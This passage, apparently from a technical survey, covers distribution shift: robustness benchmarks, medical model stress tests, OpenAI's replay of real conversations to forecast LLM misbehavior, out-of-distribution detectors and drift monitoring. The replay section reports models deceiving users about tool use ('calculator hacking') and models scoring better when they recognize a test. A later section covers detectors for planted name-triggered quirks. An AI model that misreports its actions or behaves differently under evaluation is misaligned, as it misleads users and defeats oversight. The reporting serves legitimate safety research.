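Copies of one network can differ only slightly, so comparing many designs is a fairer test of whether robustness carries over. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions to see whether robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to natural ones, meaning differences between sets of unaltered photographs. One natural test was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers had collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. People do about equally well on both sets, but the classifiers did worse on the new one.

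Among networks with standard training, accuracy on the old photographs predicted accuracy on the new ones almost perfectly. A network can therefore do well on ImageNetV2 just because it is a good classifier, the same difficulty that led Hendrycks and Dietterich to report a relative corruption error. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as whatever is left after allowing for this:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new set − accuracy that standard networks with the same old accuracy achieve on the new set

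Suppose standard networks with 80% accuracy on the old photographs have 70% accuracy on the new ones. A network with 80% accuracy on the old photographs and 73% on the new ones then has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points. If standard networks with 83% accuracy on the old photographs also reach 73% on the new ones, a network with those same scores has no effective robustness.

Among the networks with special training or extra data, Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness to artificial damage had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation (0.24²). For adversarial attacks, in which an algorithm computes small pixel changes that make a network fail, the correlation was −0.05. A developer who improved a network's score on either artificial test would have learned almost nothing about how it would handle the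 new photographs in ImageNetV2.

Some robustness transferred between tests that had something in common. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks were also steadier across neighboring video frames, which differ only slightly. Their effective robustness on one such test averaged 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than a ResNet-50 without this training, so most users would not want them. Training a network on heavily altered images gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on paintings, sculptures and other renderings of familiar objects.

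Training on larger and more varied image collections was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, the accuracy loss shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 points for a network that used an extra 300 million images. Another network trained on the same collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, so a large collection was not enough by itself.

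Taori and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy predicts performance on new photographs well, while D'Amour and colleagues found it a poor guide to performance under stress. Both findings can be true because ordinary accuracy separates weak networks from strong ones, but it doesn't help rank 50 copies of a network that all score about 75.9%. Both studies are from 2020, and all seven of Taori and colleagues' natural shifts involve photographs or video frames.

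### Attacks that developers had not trained against

Weak transfer matters even more in security, because an attacker can deliberately choose a method that the defense doesn't cover. In 2019, most defenses trained a network on images altered within a fixed limit, such as a maximum change to any pixel, and testers then attacked it within the same kind of limit. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced four new attacks and used them in ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests networks on attacks they did not meet in training. Existing defenses gave little protection against those attacks.

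Once an attack is published, developers can train their models against it, and the benchmark score then measures preparation for a known threat. ImageNet-UA therefore keeps testing models on unfamiliar attacks only if developers leave its attacks out of training. ImageNet-C has a similar rule, under which developers should not train on the kinds of image damage used in the test.

Tests built from past failures can also lose their difficulty quickly as models improve. ImageNet-A consists of photographs from the web that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that among networks better than ResNet-50, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Much of the test's difficulty was evidently specific to networks like ResNet-50.

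### Medical models

Hospital prediction models have failed in surprising ways under conditions that any doctor would have listed. Pias, Afrose and colleagues tested models that use 48 hours of intensive-care records to predict whether a patient will die in hospital (*Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, *Communications Medicine*, 2025). In the main dataset, 13.2% of patients died, so an ordinary test set contains few examples of any particular dangerous condition.

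Pias and colleagues therefore made their own examples. They took the records of five survivors whose vital signs were healthy and changed one or more signs, such as breathing rate or blood pressure, to other values within the observed range, including dangerous ones. They also varied scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates a patient's eye, verbal and motor responses. A few cases came from an algorithm that repeatedly alters a healthy patient's record in the direction that most increases the model's error. In total there were 177,507 test cases. The models failed to recognize 66% of the injuries. When only one vital sign was abnormal, the three main models classified 37.8%, 37.7% and 22.4% of critical cases correctly.

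One neural network predicted a 1% risk of death for a simulated patient with the worst possible motor response, but a 58% risk when the motor score was two points better and the other scores were the same. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, ranked the coma cases more sensibly. But for each vital sign it responded only to values that were too high or only to values that were too low, probably because its predicted risk tends to rise or fall steadily with each input.

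The developers of a mortality model would know that very slow breathing is dangerous, but they might not know that their model doesn't account for it. In this study, the testers found unforeseen failures under familiar conditions by checking each condition separately instead of relying on an average over real patients.

The 66% figure doesn't estimate how many deaths these models would miss on a ward. Doctors assessed 18 of the test cases. Pias and colleagues labeled the others from published ranges, and counted a patient as a death if a vital sign stayed at a critical level. Some patients with such readings survive, and a person who breathes abnormally for two days seldom has normal values for every other vital sign. The reversed order of the coma scores is stronger evidence of a fault because it doesn't depend on those labels.

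Stress tests of newer, general-purpose models have also found weaknesses behind good benchmark scores. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), from Microsoft Research, reports stress tests of six leading models on six medical benchmarks that include images. The models often chose the right answer even after the testers had removed the image, and trivial changes to the prompt could reverse their answers. The newer models were sometimes as brittle as older ones, or more so, despite higher scores. A model can guess some answers correctly on any multiple-choice test, but if it scores well without the scan, its score with the scan is poor evidence that it can read one. That is partly a fault of the benchmark.

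Results on one medical stress test are also a poor guide to results on another. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) describes how four models from different companies responded to changes in how a case was told. Emotional wording lowered GPT-5's score on the main index from 6.53 to 3.98, or 39%, the largest fall among the four. All four did equally well under stress at recognizing which case was more urgent. In a test with contradictory information, GPT-5 alone abandoned a correct judgment in 5 of 40 cases. A hospital that ran only the urgency test would have no reason to prefer one model to another.

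### Replaying real conversations

Testers can take conditions from real use instead of inventing them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this before it releases a language model. The company samples recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and a grading model counts 20 known kinds, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The share of replies with each known kind is the forecast of how often it will occur in the released model. After release, OpenAI checks the forecast by grading real traffic the same way.

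In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues compared replay with the company's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of prohibited content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, replay correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall in 92% of cases. The challenging prompts did so in 54%, little better than chance. Across all kinds of misbehavior that changed this much, replay was right 84% of the time. Its typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

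Williams and colleagues also uncovered a failure that nobody had listed beforehand when they replayed older conversations using GPT-5.1. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found the behavior at a similar rate with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Those conversations predate GPT-5.1, so ordinary old questions can bring out a new failure. But OpenAI already knew about the behavior when Williams and colleagues ran their audit, and it was fairly common, so this one success does not show how many rarer failures the audit would find.

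The method's worst forecast was a later one for the same behavior, calculator hacking. Replay predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

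For GPT-5.4, replay predicted rates of misbehavior no better overall than assuming that each kind would stay as common as in the previous model. Replay came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds. Eleven kinds became at least 1.5 times more or less common, and replay came closer for 8 of those. Replay therefore helps most when behavior changes, which is when a warning is most useful, but its users cannot know beforehand which kinds of misbehavior will change.

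Realistic conversations also reduce the risk that a capable model behaves better because it detects a test. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labeled as tests about 5% of real conversations, about the same share of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations. A model may therefore score well on a traditional evaluation partly because it recognizes the test.

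Agents are harder to replay because an unreleased agent with real tools could damage live systems. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judging model given a real and an imitated run side by side picked the imitation as the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitator had the original run, a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

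All these results come from OpenAI researchers evaluating their own method on private data. Outsiders can partly replace that data with WildChat. Forecasts for three GPT-5 models based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. But in Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to agents as for the other kinds. WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools, so it contains few situations in which an agent could go wrong.

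### Could a broad enough set of stresses cover the unknown?

Even if each stress test measures something narrow, a defender of stress testing could argue that the solution is to run many of them. A result from Sheahan and Carroll seems to support this. They ranked models from several companies by how often a judging model found any fault in their replies to WildChat prompts. They then compared this ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long scenarios to provoke serious misbehavior such as deception. The two sets of tests have little in common, but the rank correlation was 0.973 for the 11 models in both.

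Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the two scores and do not choose between them. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs behavior when the stakes are high. Or both scores may depend mainly on common faults, such as invented facts, in which case their agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious failures. The second explanation fits the image studies better. In those studies, stronger networks did better on nearly every test. But after Taori and colleagues adjusted for general quality, even an average over many kinds of artificial damage hardly predicted robustness on new photographs. A broad set of tests can show which model is better overall and still miss the particular failure that matters to an operator.

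More tests cover more conditions, but the number of possible combinations grows much faster. Twenty listed conditions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Replay needs no list, but it covers combinations in proportion to how often users produce them, so it leaves out the rare ones. OpenAI says it cannot expect the method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and correcting for this afterward, as in importance sampling.

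No sample of past conversations, however large, contains requests that users will make only after a new tool exists. Williams and colleagues say that even the corrected sampling would not be enough if a model's new abilities create risks that old conversations do not bring out. Replay therefore works well for finding new failures in familiar use, less well when what people ask changes gradually, and poorly as preparation for unfamiliar use.

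Developers can add new conditions to their tests after something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a new model after several incidents and turned the observed failures into adversarial evaluations. According to the company, improvements on these evaluations led to safer behavior in use. This is evidence that better tests help, but it comes from the developer and concerns failures that had already happened. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, writes that some failures "arise only once models are exposed to the full distribution of real-world use", however extensive the testing. She proposes using a reasoning model to look for these failures in users' responses to bad answers.

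## How does a detector recognise an unfamiliar input, and how often is it right?

Stress tests end when a system goes into use, so developers also build in detectors that score each input as it arrives. Most research on these detectors concerns image classifiers. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source or class than the training data. Many detectors compute their score from numbers that the classifier already produces, so they require little extra computation and no retraining of the classifier.

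### Three scores

A neural network classifies an image in two stages. It first turns the image into a list of numbers called features. It then combines the features into one number for each class, called a logit, and the class with the largest logit is its answer. The softmax function converts the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The simplest detector uses the largest of these values, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). It flags an image when the MSP is low, on the assumption that a network is less certain about unfamiliar images.

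That assumption often fails, because a network can give a high probability to an image far from anything in its training data. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the energy instead:

E = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Ordinary training tends to lower the energy a network assigns to its training images, so the detector flags images with high energy as unfamiliar. Developers can apply this score to an already trained network by changing only the scoring formula, as *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) does with a plant disease classifier.

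Suppose a network classifies photographs as cat, dog or horse. The table shows its logits for three photographs and the two scores calculated from them.

| Photograph | Logits (cat, dog, horse) | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear picture of a cat | 10, 5, 4 | 0.991 | −10.01 |
| An object of no known class | 6, 1, 0 | 0.991 | −6.01 |
| A cat and a dog side by side | 9, 9, 2 | 0.500 | −9.69 |

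The cat and the unknown object have the same MSP because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 4 from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the energy by 4. The picture with two animals has a low MSP even though both animals are familiar, but its energy is close to that of the clear cat. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The MSP was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number, but their energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11.

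Mahalanobis distance uses the features rather than the logits. The developer calculates the average features μ_c of the training images in each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new image with features h, the squared distance to class c is:

d² = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The score is the distance to the nearest class, and a large score raises an alarm. If the features are uncorrelated, the squared distance d² is the sum of the squared gaps in each feature, measured in standard deviations, so a gap counts for less in a feature that normally varies a lot. For an image that lies 4 units from the class average in a single feature, d² is 16 if that feature has a standard deviation of 1, but 1 if the standard deviation is 4.

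### Setting the threshold

A developer can set the alarm threshold using only normal inputs, as Liu and colleagues do. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 normal photographs that the network did not train on have energies below −7.5. An alarm set to go off above −7.5 will then go off falsely for about 5% of similar photographs. Of the three pictures in the table, only the unknown object would set it off. If the same procedure gave an MSP threshold of 0.6, only the cat and dog would set off the alarm.

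This procedure sets the false alarm rate but not the detection rate, which depends on anomalies that the developer has not collected. The false alarm rate stays at 5% only while normal inputs stay the same, and a new camera could push many ordinary photographs over the threshold. When anomalies are rare, most alarms at this setting will be false, as in the earlier example of a service with a million requests a day.

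Researchers often report the share of anomalies a detector misses when its false alarm rate is 5%. A detector that guessed at random would miss 95%. Many papers call this miss rate FPR95, but others use the same abbreviation for the false alarm rate at which a detector catches 95% of anomalies. All miss rates below are for a 5% false alarm rate.

Liu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network on six other image collections. On average, MSP missed 51.0% of the anomalies and energy missed 33.0%. Energy's miss rate ranged from 8.3% on one set of scenes to 52.8% on pictures of textures. The two methods were much closer in average AUROC, at 0.909 for MSP and 0.919 for energy, and MSP had the higher AUROC on textures and house numbers.

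They then trained the network further, using images from a large web collection as examples of anomalies, and the miss rate for energy fell to 3.3%. The collection did not include CIFAR-10's images, but such a broad collection probably contains images similar to the test anomalies. The 3.3% is therefore a poor estimate of the miss rate for anomalies unlike anything in either collection.

### Why estimating probabilities directly does not solve the problem

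MSP, energy and Mahalanobis distance all reuse a network that developers trained for another task. Generative models can misjudge unfamiliar images, although they seem better suited to detection because they learn the distribution of the training images and many can estimate how probable a new image is. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick and others, 2019) showed that a model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images. A detector that raised an alarm at low probabilities would therefore have ranked the CIFAR-10 images as less familiar than the house numbers.

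One reason is that the most probable single outcome may be very atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. But its probability is only about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, and anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin. Likewise, an image can have a high probability density and still be unlike anything the model normally produces.

A better model of the normal data can even be a worse detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example in which each input is a single number instead of an image. Normal values follow a bell curve centered on 0 and anomalies follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A correct model of the normal data assigns lower probability to values farther from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86.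 A model that wrongly centers the normal data on −100 assigns lower probability to larger values throughout this range, and its AUROC is about 0.92. The wrong model does better only because the anomalies happen to be larger than the normal values on average. If they had been centered on −2, its AUROC would have been 0.08.

Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real image data. They modeled the features of ImageNet photographs and then made the model steadily worse by simplifying its covariance matrix, and detection improved at each step. For models of celebrity faces, a better fit to the faces did not consistently help in detecting CIFAR-10 images. According to Li and colleagues, a detector should instead estimate the probability that an input x is an anomaly. By Bayes' rule, this grows with the following ratio:

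p(x | anomaly) / p(x | normal)

A likelihood ratio test divides an input's probability among anomalies by its probability among normal data. A generative model trained on normal data estimates only the probability among normal data, and nobody knows what anomalies will look like under an unforeseen condition.

### Near and far anomalies

Anomalies are harder to detect the more they resemble the normal data. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark that compares detectors under common rules, therefore divides its test sets into near and far anomalies. A near anomaly belongs to a new class but has the same general style as the training images, while a far anomaly also differs obviously in style. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, photographs of apples or bottles are near anomalies, and handwritten digits or pictures of textures are far ones.

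*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark to ImageNet and nearly 40 methods. It also tightened the rules so that scores would reflect anomalies the developers had not tuned for. Developers may tune a detector's settings on some anomalies, but these must come from different classes than the test anomalies. The first version had allowed some anomalies used in training to come from the test classes, which, according to Zhang and colleagues, silently turned detection into ordinary classification.

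No method performed best on every dataset. Zhang and colleagues also report that AUROC was often much lower on near anomalies than on far ones. For ImageNet, however, they sorted the collections into near and far by how hard they were for detectors, so the sorting itself created part of that gap. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) also found near anomalies harder to detect, though not always by much. In one of their comparisons, a detector that uses the largest logit missed 30.8% of near anomalies and 24.8% of far ones.

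Detecting unfamiliar inputs is difficult on ImageNet, even with well-trained networks. Li and colleagues tested 14 such networks with logit-based scores, including maximum softmax probability (MSP) and energy, and the average miss rate was over 60%.

### The best detector changes with the data

A developer will probably choose a detector that did well on a benchmark. De la Jara and colleagues tested whether the benchmark ranking holds elsewhere. They applied seven detectors to CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can sort images into classes given only the class names, and used 17 image collections to vary what counted as normal. The table shows the miss rates of four of the detectors on seven of the collections. NegLabel compares each image with the class names and with thousands of other words from WordNet, a large dictionary database.

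| Normal images | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 68% | 97% | 96% | 47% |
| Bird species | 77% | 21% | 2% | 2% |
| Satellite images | 98% | 22% | 0% | 38% |
| Simple line drawings | 97% | 16% | 0% | 45% |
| Infographics | 90% | 100% | 81% | 49% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 87% | 78% | 39% | 89% |
| Handwritten digits | 35% | 33% | 0% | 70% |

Mahalanobis distance had the lowest average miss rate, 34.9% over 16 of the collections, but it missed nearly every anomaly on ImageNet. Each of the seven detectors missed more than 80% of anomalies on at least one collection. Replacing CLIP with a different image model could also change which detector was best.

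De la Jara and colleagues attribute the reversals to two properties of the logits. The level is how strongly an image matches its best class, and the sharpness is how far that class stands out from the others. In the example with three classes, the clear cat and the unknown object had the same sharpness but different levels. MSP uses sharpness, which works fairly well on ImageNet because a familiar photograph usually matches one of the 1,000 classes much better than the rest. Even a normal satellite image matches no class name much better than the others, so sharpness is a poor guide to whether a satellite image is unfamiliar.

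Another reason energy failed on ImageNet is that CLIP's raw logits differ so little that the energy depends almost entirely on their average and hardly at all on the best match. For example, logits of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 give an energy of −1.302. Logits of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05 have the same average and give −1.310, although the best match is a third higher. The poor result therefore applies to energy at CLIP's raw scale, and rescaling the logits could change it.

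Some of the zeros in the table reflect easy tests. For most of the collections, the anomalies came from the same pool of images, mainly photographs, so a detector for satellite images or line drawings mostly had to tell those apart from photographs. De la Jara and colleagues also left in some categories that appeared in both the pool and the normal data, and they describe these cases as stress tests rather than strict tests of new classes.

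As a remedy, De la Jara and colleagues combine scores so that one unusual score is enough to raise an alarm. Their method ranks an image's level, sharpness and original detector score against those of normal images, and uses the lowest of the three percentiles. An image at the 60th percentile for the original score, the 70th for sharpness and the 2nd for level therefore counts as being at the 2nd. On five OpenOOD tasks, this lowered the average miss rate of one softmax detector from 42.6% to 30.5%. However, they had developed the method on smaller versions of the same tasks. When they transferred it unchanged to two other image models, the detector got worse on 5 of 10 model-and-task pairs.

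### Worse than guessing on medical images

A detector can also rank images in reverse, rating anomalous images as more normal than normal ones. Wisell and Sekeh (2026) found this in *SABRE* when they moved CLIP-based detectors from everyday photographs to microscope images of tissue. In the photograph test, the normal images came from ImageNet classes, and the anomalies were pictures of plants and animals from other classes. In the main tissue test, five types of colorectal tissue, including fat, muscle and tumor, counted as normal. The anomalies were three types that the detectors had not been fitted to, including mucus and dead tissue. The table shows the AUROC.

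| Detector | Everyday photographs | Colorectal tissue | Colorectal tissue, other scanners | Stomach tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.879 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.405 |
| Energy | 0.985 | 0.436 | 0.677 | 0.514 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.931 | 0.796 | 0.708 | 0.535 |

With an AUROC of 0.299, MSP ranks a normal image as more anomalous than a real anomaly about 70% of the time. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.701, but the hospital would need labeled anomalies to discover that the ranking was reversed. If it set the threshold on normal data alone, the false alarm rate would be 5% as planned, but the detector would catch fewer anomalies than the hospital expected from its AUROC on photographs.

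BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images and captions, improved every detector on the main tissue test. Mahalanobis distance and similar methods still did better than those that rely on the network's confidence.

Wisell and Sekeh's remedy is to weight each detector by its AUROC on a small labeled sample from the hospital's own data, and fifty examples were enough. A detector with AUROC A gets the weight 2A − 1, or zero if that is negative. On the colorectal images, Mahalanobis distance would get a weight of about 0.59 and MSP would get zero. SABRE also uses language models to decide which detectors to run on each image. Its AUROC was 0.763, close to the best single detector's AUROC of about 0.80. Choosing detectors at random with the same weights gave 0.766, so the improvement came from measuring the detectors and not from the language models' choices.

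However, half of those examples were anomalies, drawn from the same pool of held-out tissue types as the test anomalies. A hospital can use the sample to learn which detector recognizes mucus and dead tissue, but a different detector might work better on a kind of tissue missing from the sample. On the stomach images, no detector did much better than guessing, and reweighting could not change that.

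### Do classifiers contain the information a detector needs?

Li and colleagues see these failures as signs of a basic mistake in the approach. Training only rewards a classifier for learning features that separate its classes from one another, so it may not learn the features that separate them from everything else. They trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. The network could separate cats from vehicles without features that distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two animals overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

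Even when the features contain a useful difference, the detector may not find it. When Li and colleagues limited Mahalanobis distance to the features that best revealed a particular collection of anomalies, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But features selected for one collection made the detector worse on others, and selecting them required examples of the anomalies.

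Scores based on logits have a different weakness, because they measure uncertainty about which known class is correct. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, like the picture of the cat and dog. The scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6 when used to tell those photographs apart from real anomalies. An anomaly can also look like a clear example of a known class. All the scores did about as well as guessing on pictures of striped textures.

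The usual fixes help only partly. One is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Another fix is to use larger networks with more training data, which learn more of the relevant features, but slowly. In a difficult ImageNet test, Li and colleagues estimate that even with DINOv2, a very large network, no score based on its features could bring the error down to 5%.

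That estimate may not be the best possible result. Li and colleagues obtained it by training a classifier on the features of both normal images and anomalies and measuring its remaining errors. The classifier was linear, so it could separate the two groups only with a flat boundary. A curved boundary might do better, and so might features from an earlier layer of the network. But either would still need information about the anomalies, which a developer preparing for unforeseen inputs doesn't have.

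### Mathematical limits

Lily Zhang and others proved in 2021 that for every detector based on a single score, there is some change in the data that it cannot detect. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) restate and extend the theorem in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A small example shows why it holds. Suppose there are four possible inputs. A and B both get a score of 2, and C and D both get a score of 5. In normal use, A makes up 30% of inputs, B 20%, C 40% and D 10%. After a change, half of the inputs are B and half are D. Both before and after the change, the score is 2 half the time and 5 half the time. The alarm therefore goes off equally often before and after the change, whatever the threshold, so the detection rate equals the false alarm rate.

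The theorem requires only that different inputs can have the same score, which is true of any practical score for images. Jaziri and colleagues propose using many measurements instead of one, taken while a diffusion model (a generative model that removes noise step by step) reconstructs the image. This makes changes harder to miss, but different images can still have identical measurements, so some changes would remain undetectable in principle.

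In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and others asked whether any method could learn to detect anomalies from normal examples alone. Their standard was probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A method meets it if, given enough data, it will very probably come as close as desired to the lowest achievable error, whatever distribution the data come from. According to Jaziri and colleagues' summary of the result, no method can do this in general. Learning becomes possible when the anomalies have some known relation to the normal data, or when the rules the method may choose from are suitably restricted.

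When normal and anomalous inputs overlap, normal training data alone may not be enough to determine which inputs a detector should reject. Suppose blurred images make up 10% of normal inputs at two hospitals. At the first, no anomalies are blurred, so the best rule accepts blurred images. At the second, 90% of anomalies are blurred, and if anomalies are about as common as normal images, the best rule rejects blurred images. The normal training data are identical at both hospitals, so a method that learns only from those data must choose the same rule for both, and that rule will be wrong at one of them.

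These theorems show that some change will defeat any given detector, but not that an operator will encounter such a change. In practice, normal and anomalous images may hardly overlap, as with satellite images and ordinary photographs. A developer can also assume something about the anomalies, for instance that they will lie far from the normal data in the network's features, and the detector will work to the extent that the assumption is true. The theorems do rule out a detector that works for every unforeseen condition without any such assumption.

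Measurements of a network may also help in choosing a detector for it, even though detector rankings change. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tried to predict which detectors would suit a network from eight measurements of its features and weights, such as how tightly each class clusters. They fitted the prediction on networks of one design and tested it on another. For each test network, they measured the gap in performance between the best detector on the predicted shortlist and the best of all the detectors. This gap was 55% to 80% smaller than when they used the strongest single detector for every network. The method needs no anomalies for the new network, but it learned from other networks' results on known anomalies, so it too relies on future anomalies resembling past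 ones.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

An operator usually cares more about whether the system's answer is wrong than about whether the input is unfamiliar. A classifier can be right about an unfamiliar image, such as a dog in fog, and wrong about an ordinary one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin et al., 2023) therefore argues that researchers should judge a safety monitor by how well it catches the model's errors.

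Suppose a classifier receives 900 familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones. It gets 45 of the familiar images and 60 of the unfamiliar ones wrong. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would flag only the 100 unfamiliar ones and have an AUROC of 1. It would catch 60 of the 105 errors, miss the other 45, and flag 40 correct answers. Those 40 alarms would waste some time if a person checks each flagged image, and could do harm if each alarm stops a vehicle.

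The two jobs also need different scores. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple probability scores like MSP were the best at catching a classifier's mistakes, while other scores were usually better at catching unfamiliar images. This partly answers Li and colleagues' objection to MSP, because uncertainty about which known class is correct is a sensible measure of whether the answer may be wrong, even though it is a poor measure of whether an image is unfamiliar. An operator who has to choose one detector therefore needs to decide first whether catching mistakes or catching unfamiliar images matters more.

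One test in OpenOOD v1.5 combines the two aims by adding blurred and otherwise altered pictures of known classes to the normal images. A detector should accept a blurred picture of a dog but still reject an object of an unknown class. Zhang and colleagues report that this was a significant challenge for every current approach.

Training a network to detect anomalies can make it less reliable on altered images of known classes. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about a set of outside images. It became better at detecting most kinds of new classes, but its accuracy on altered images of the ten known classes fell by more than 10%. A system trained to flag unfamiliar inputs may therefore work less well in conditions such as fog.

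An operator also can't tell from an alarm alone what to do next. A dirty lens needs cleaning, while a new kind of object may mean that the network needs more training. Jaziri and colleagues found that several detectors, tested on a CIFAR-10 network, separated anomalies from normal images well. But the scores for different kinds of anomaly, such as altered CIFAR-10 images and pictures of butterflies, overlapped heavily, so an operator with only the score would often be unable to identify the kind of problem.

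### Language models and their internal activations

Scores based on a model's output are similarly unreliable for text. Li and colleagues tested them on BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At a 5% false alarm rate, the scores missed more than 95% of the examples from the SNLI dataset and more than 92% of those from QNLI, about as many as random guessing would miss.

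Failing to flag QNLI inputs is more serious than failing to flag SNLI inputs. SNLI involves the same three judgments about sentences from a different source, so BART may well have answered many of its examples correctly. The QNLI task is to decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question. None of BART's three labels is a suitable reply, so the user gets a wrong kind of answer whenever the detector misses a QNLI input.

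A detector can instead use a language model's activations, the numbers its internal layers compute while it processes text. The developer records activations on trusted prompts, and the detector raises an alarm when those for a new prompt differ too much, as measured, for example, by Mahalanobis distance. Developers hope this will reveal when a model produces a normal-looking answer in an unusual way.

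*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested detectors on language models trained to answer most prompts correctly but make systematic errors when a particular name appears. Some detectors distinguished the two kinds of prompt very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. The paper concludes that the approach may be useful where the stakes are low, and that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them. The researchers had planted the quirks themselves, so they could check which detector worked on each task. An operator looking for a quirk that nobody planted would have no labeled examples for that check.

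## How do operators notice that a deployed model has got worse?

A detector that scores one input at a time can miss a decline in the model's performance, because each input may look ordinary while the mix of inputs, or the right answers to them, changes. So operators also track the model's behavior over many cases, which engineers call drift monitoring. The most direct method is to count how often the model's answers are wrong, but in many uses the correct answers arrive late or never.

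### Why accuracy is hard to watch

A prediction that a patient will die within 14 days can take 14 days to check. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. An open-ended question to a chatbot may have no correct answer on record, and hiring experts to grade the responses is expensive.

A model can also affect the outcome data that operators use to evaluate it. If a bank refuses a purchase because a fraud model gave it a high score, the bank may never learn whether the purchase was legitimate. In Wong and colleagues' 2026 study of the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital stay counted as sepsis only if staff had ordered a body fluid culture and given antibiotics, among other criteria. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct.

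Even when the correct answers needed to check a model arrive promptly, operators need a lot of them. If a model is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy on 100 cases has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a real fall to 85% is hard to tell from chance. With 2,500 cases the standard error is 0.6 points and the fall is obvious. A hospital whose doctors check 100 cases a month would need about two years to collect 2,500.

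### Comparing old inputs with new ones

Operators can use a two-sample test as a substitute for measuring accuracy. The test estimates whether two batches of data could plausibly have come from the same source. Operators compare each new batch of inputs with a saved batch of old ones, so they don't need to know the correct answers.

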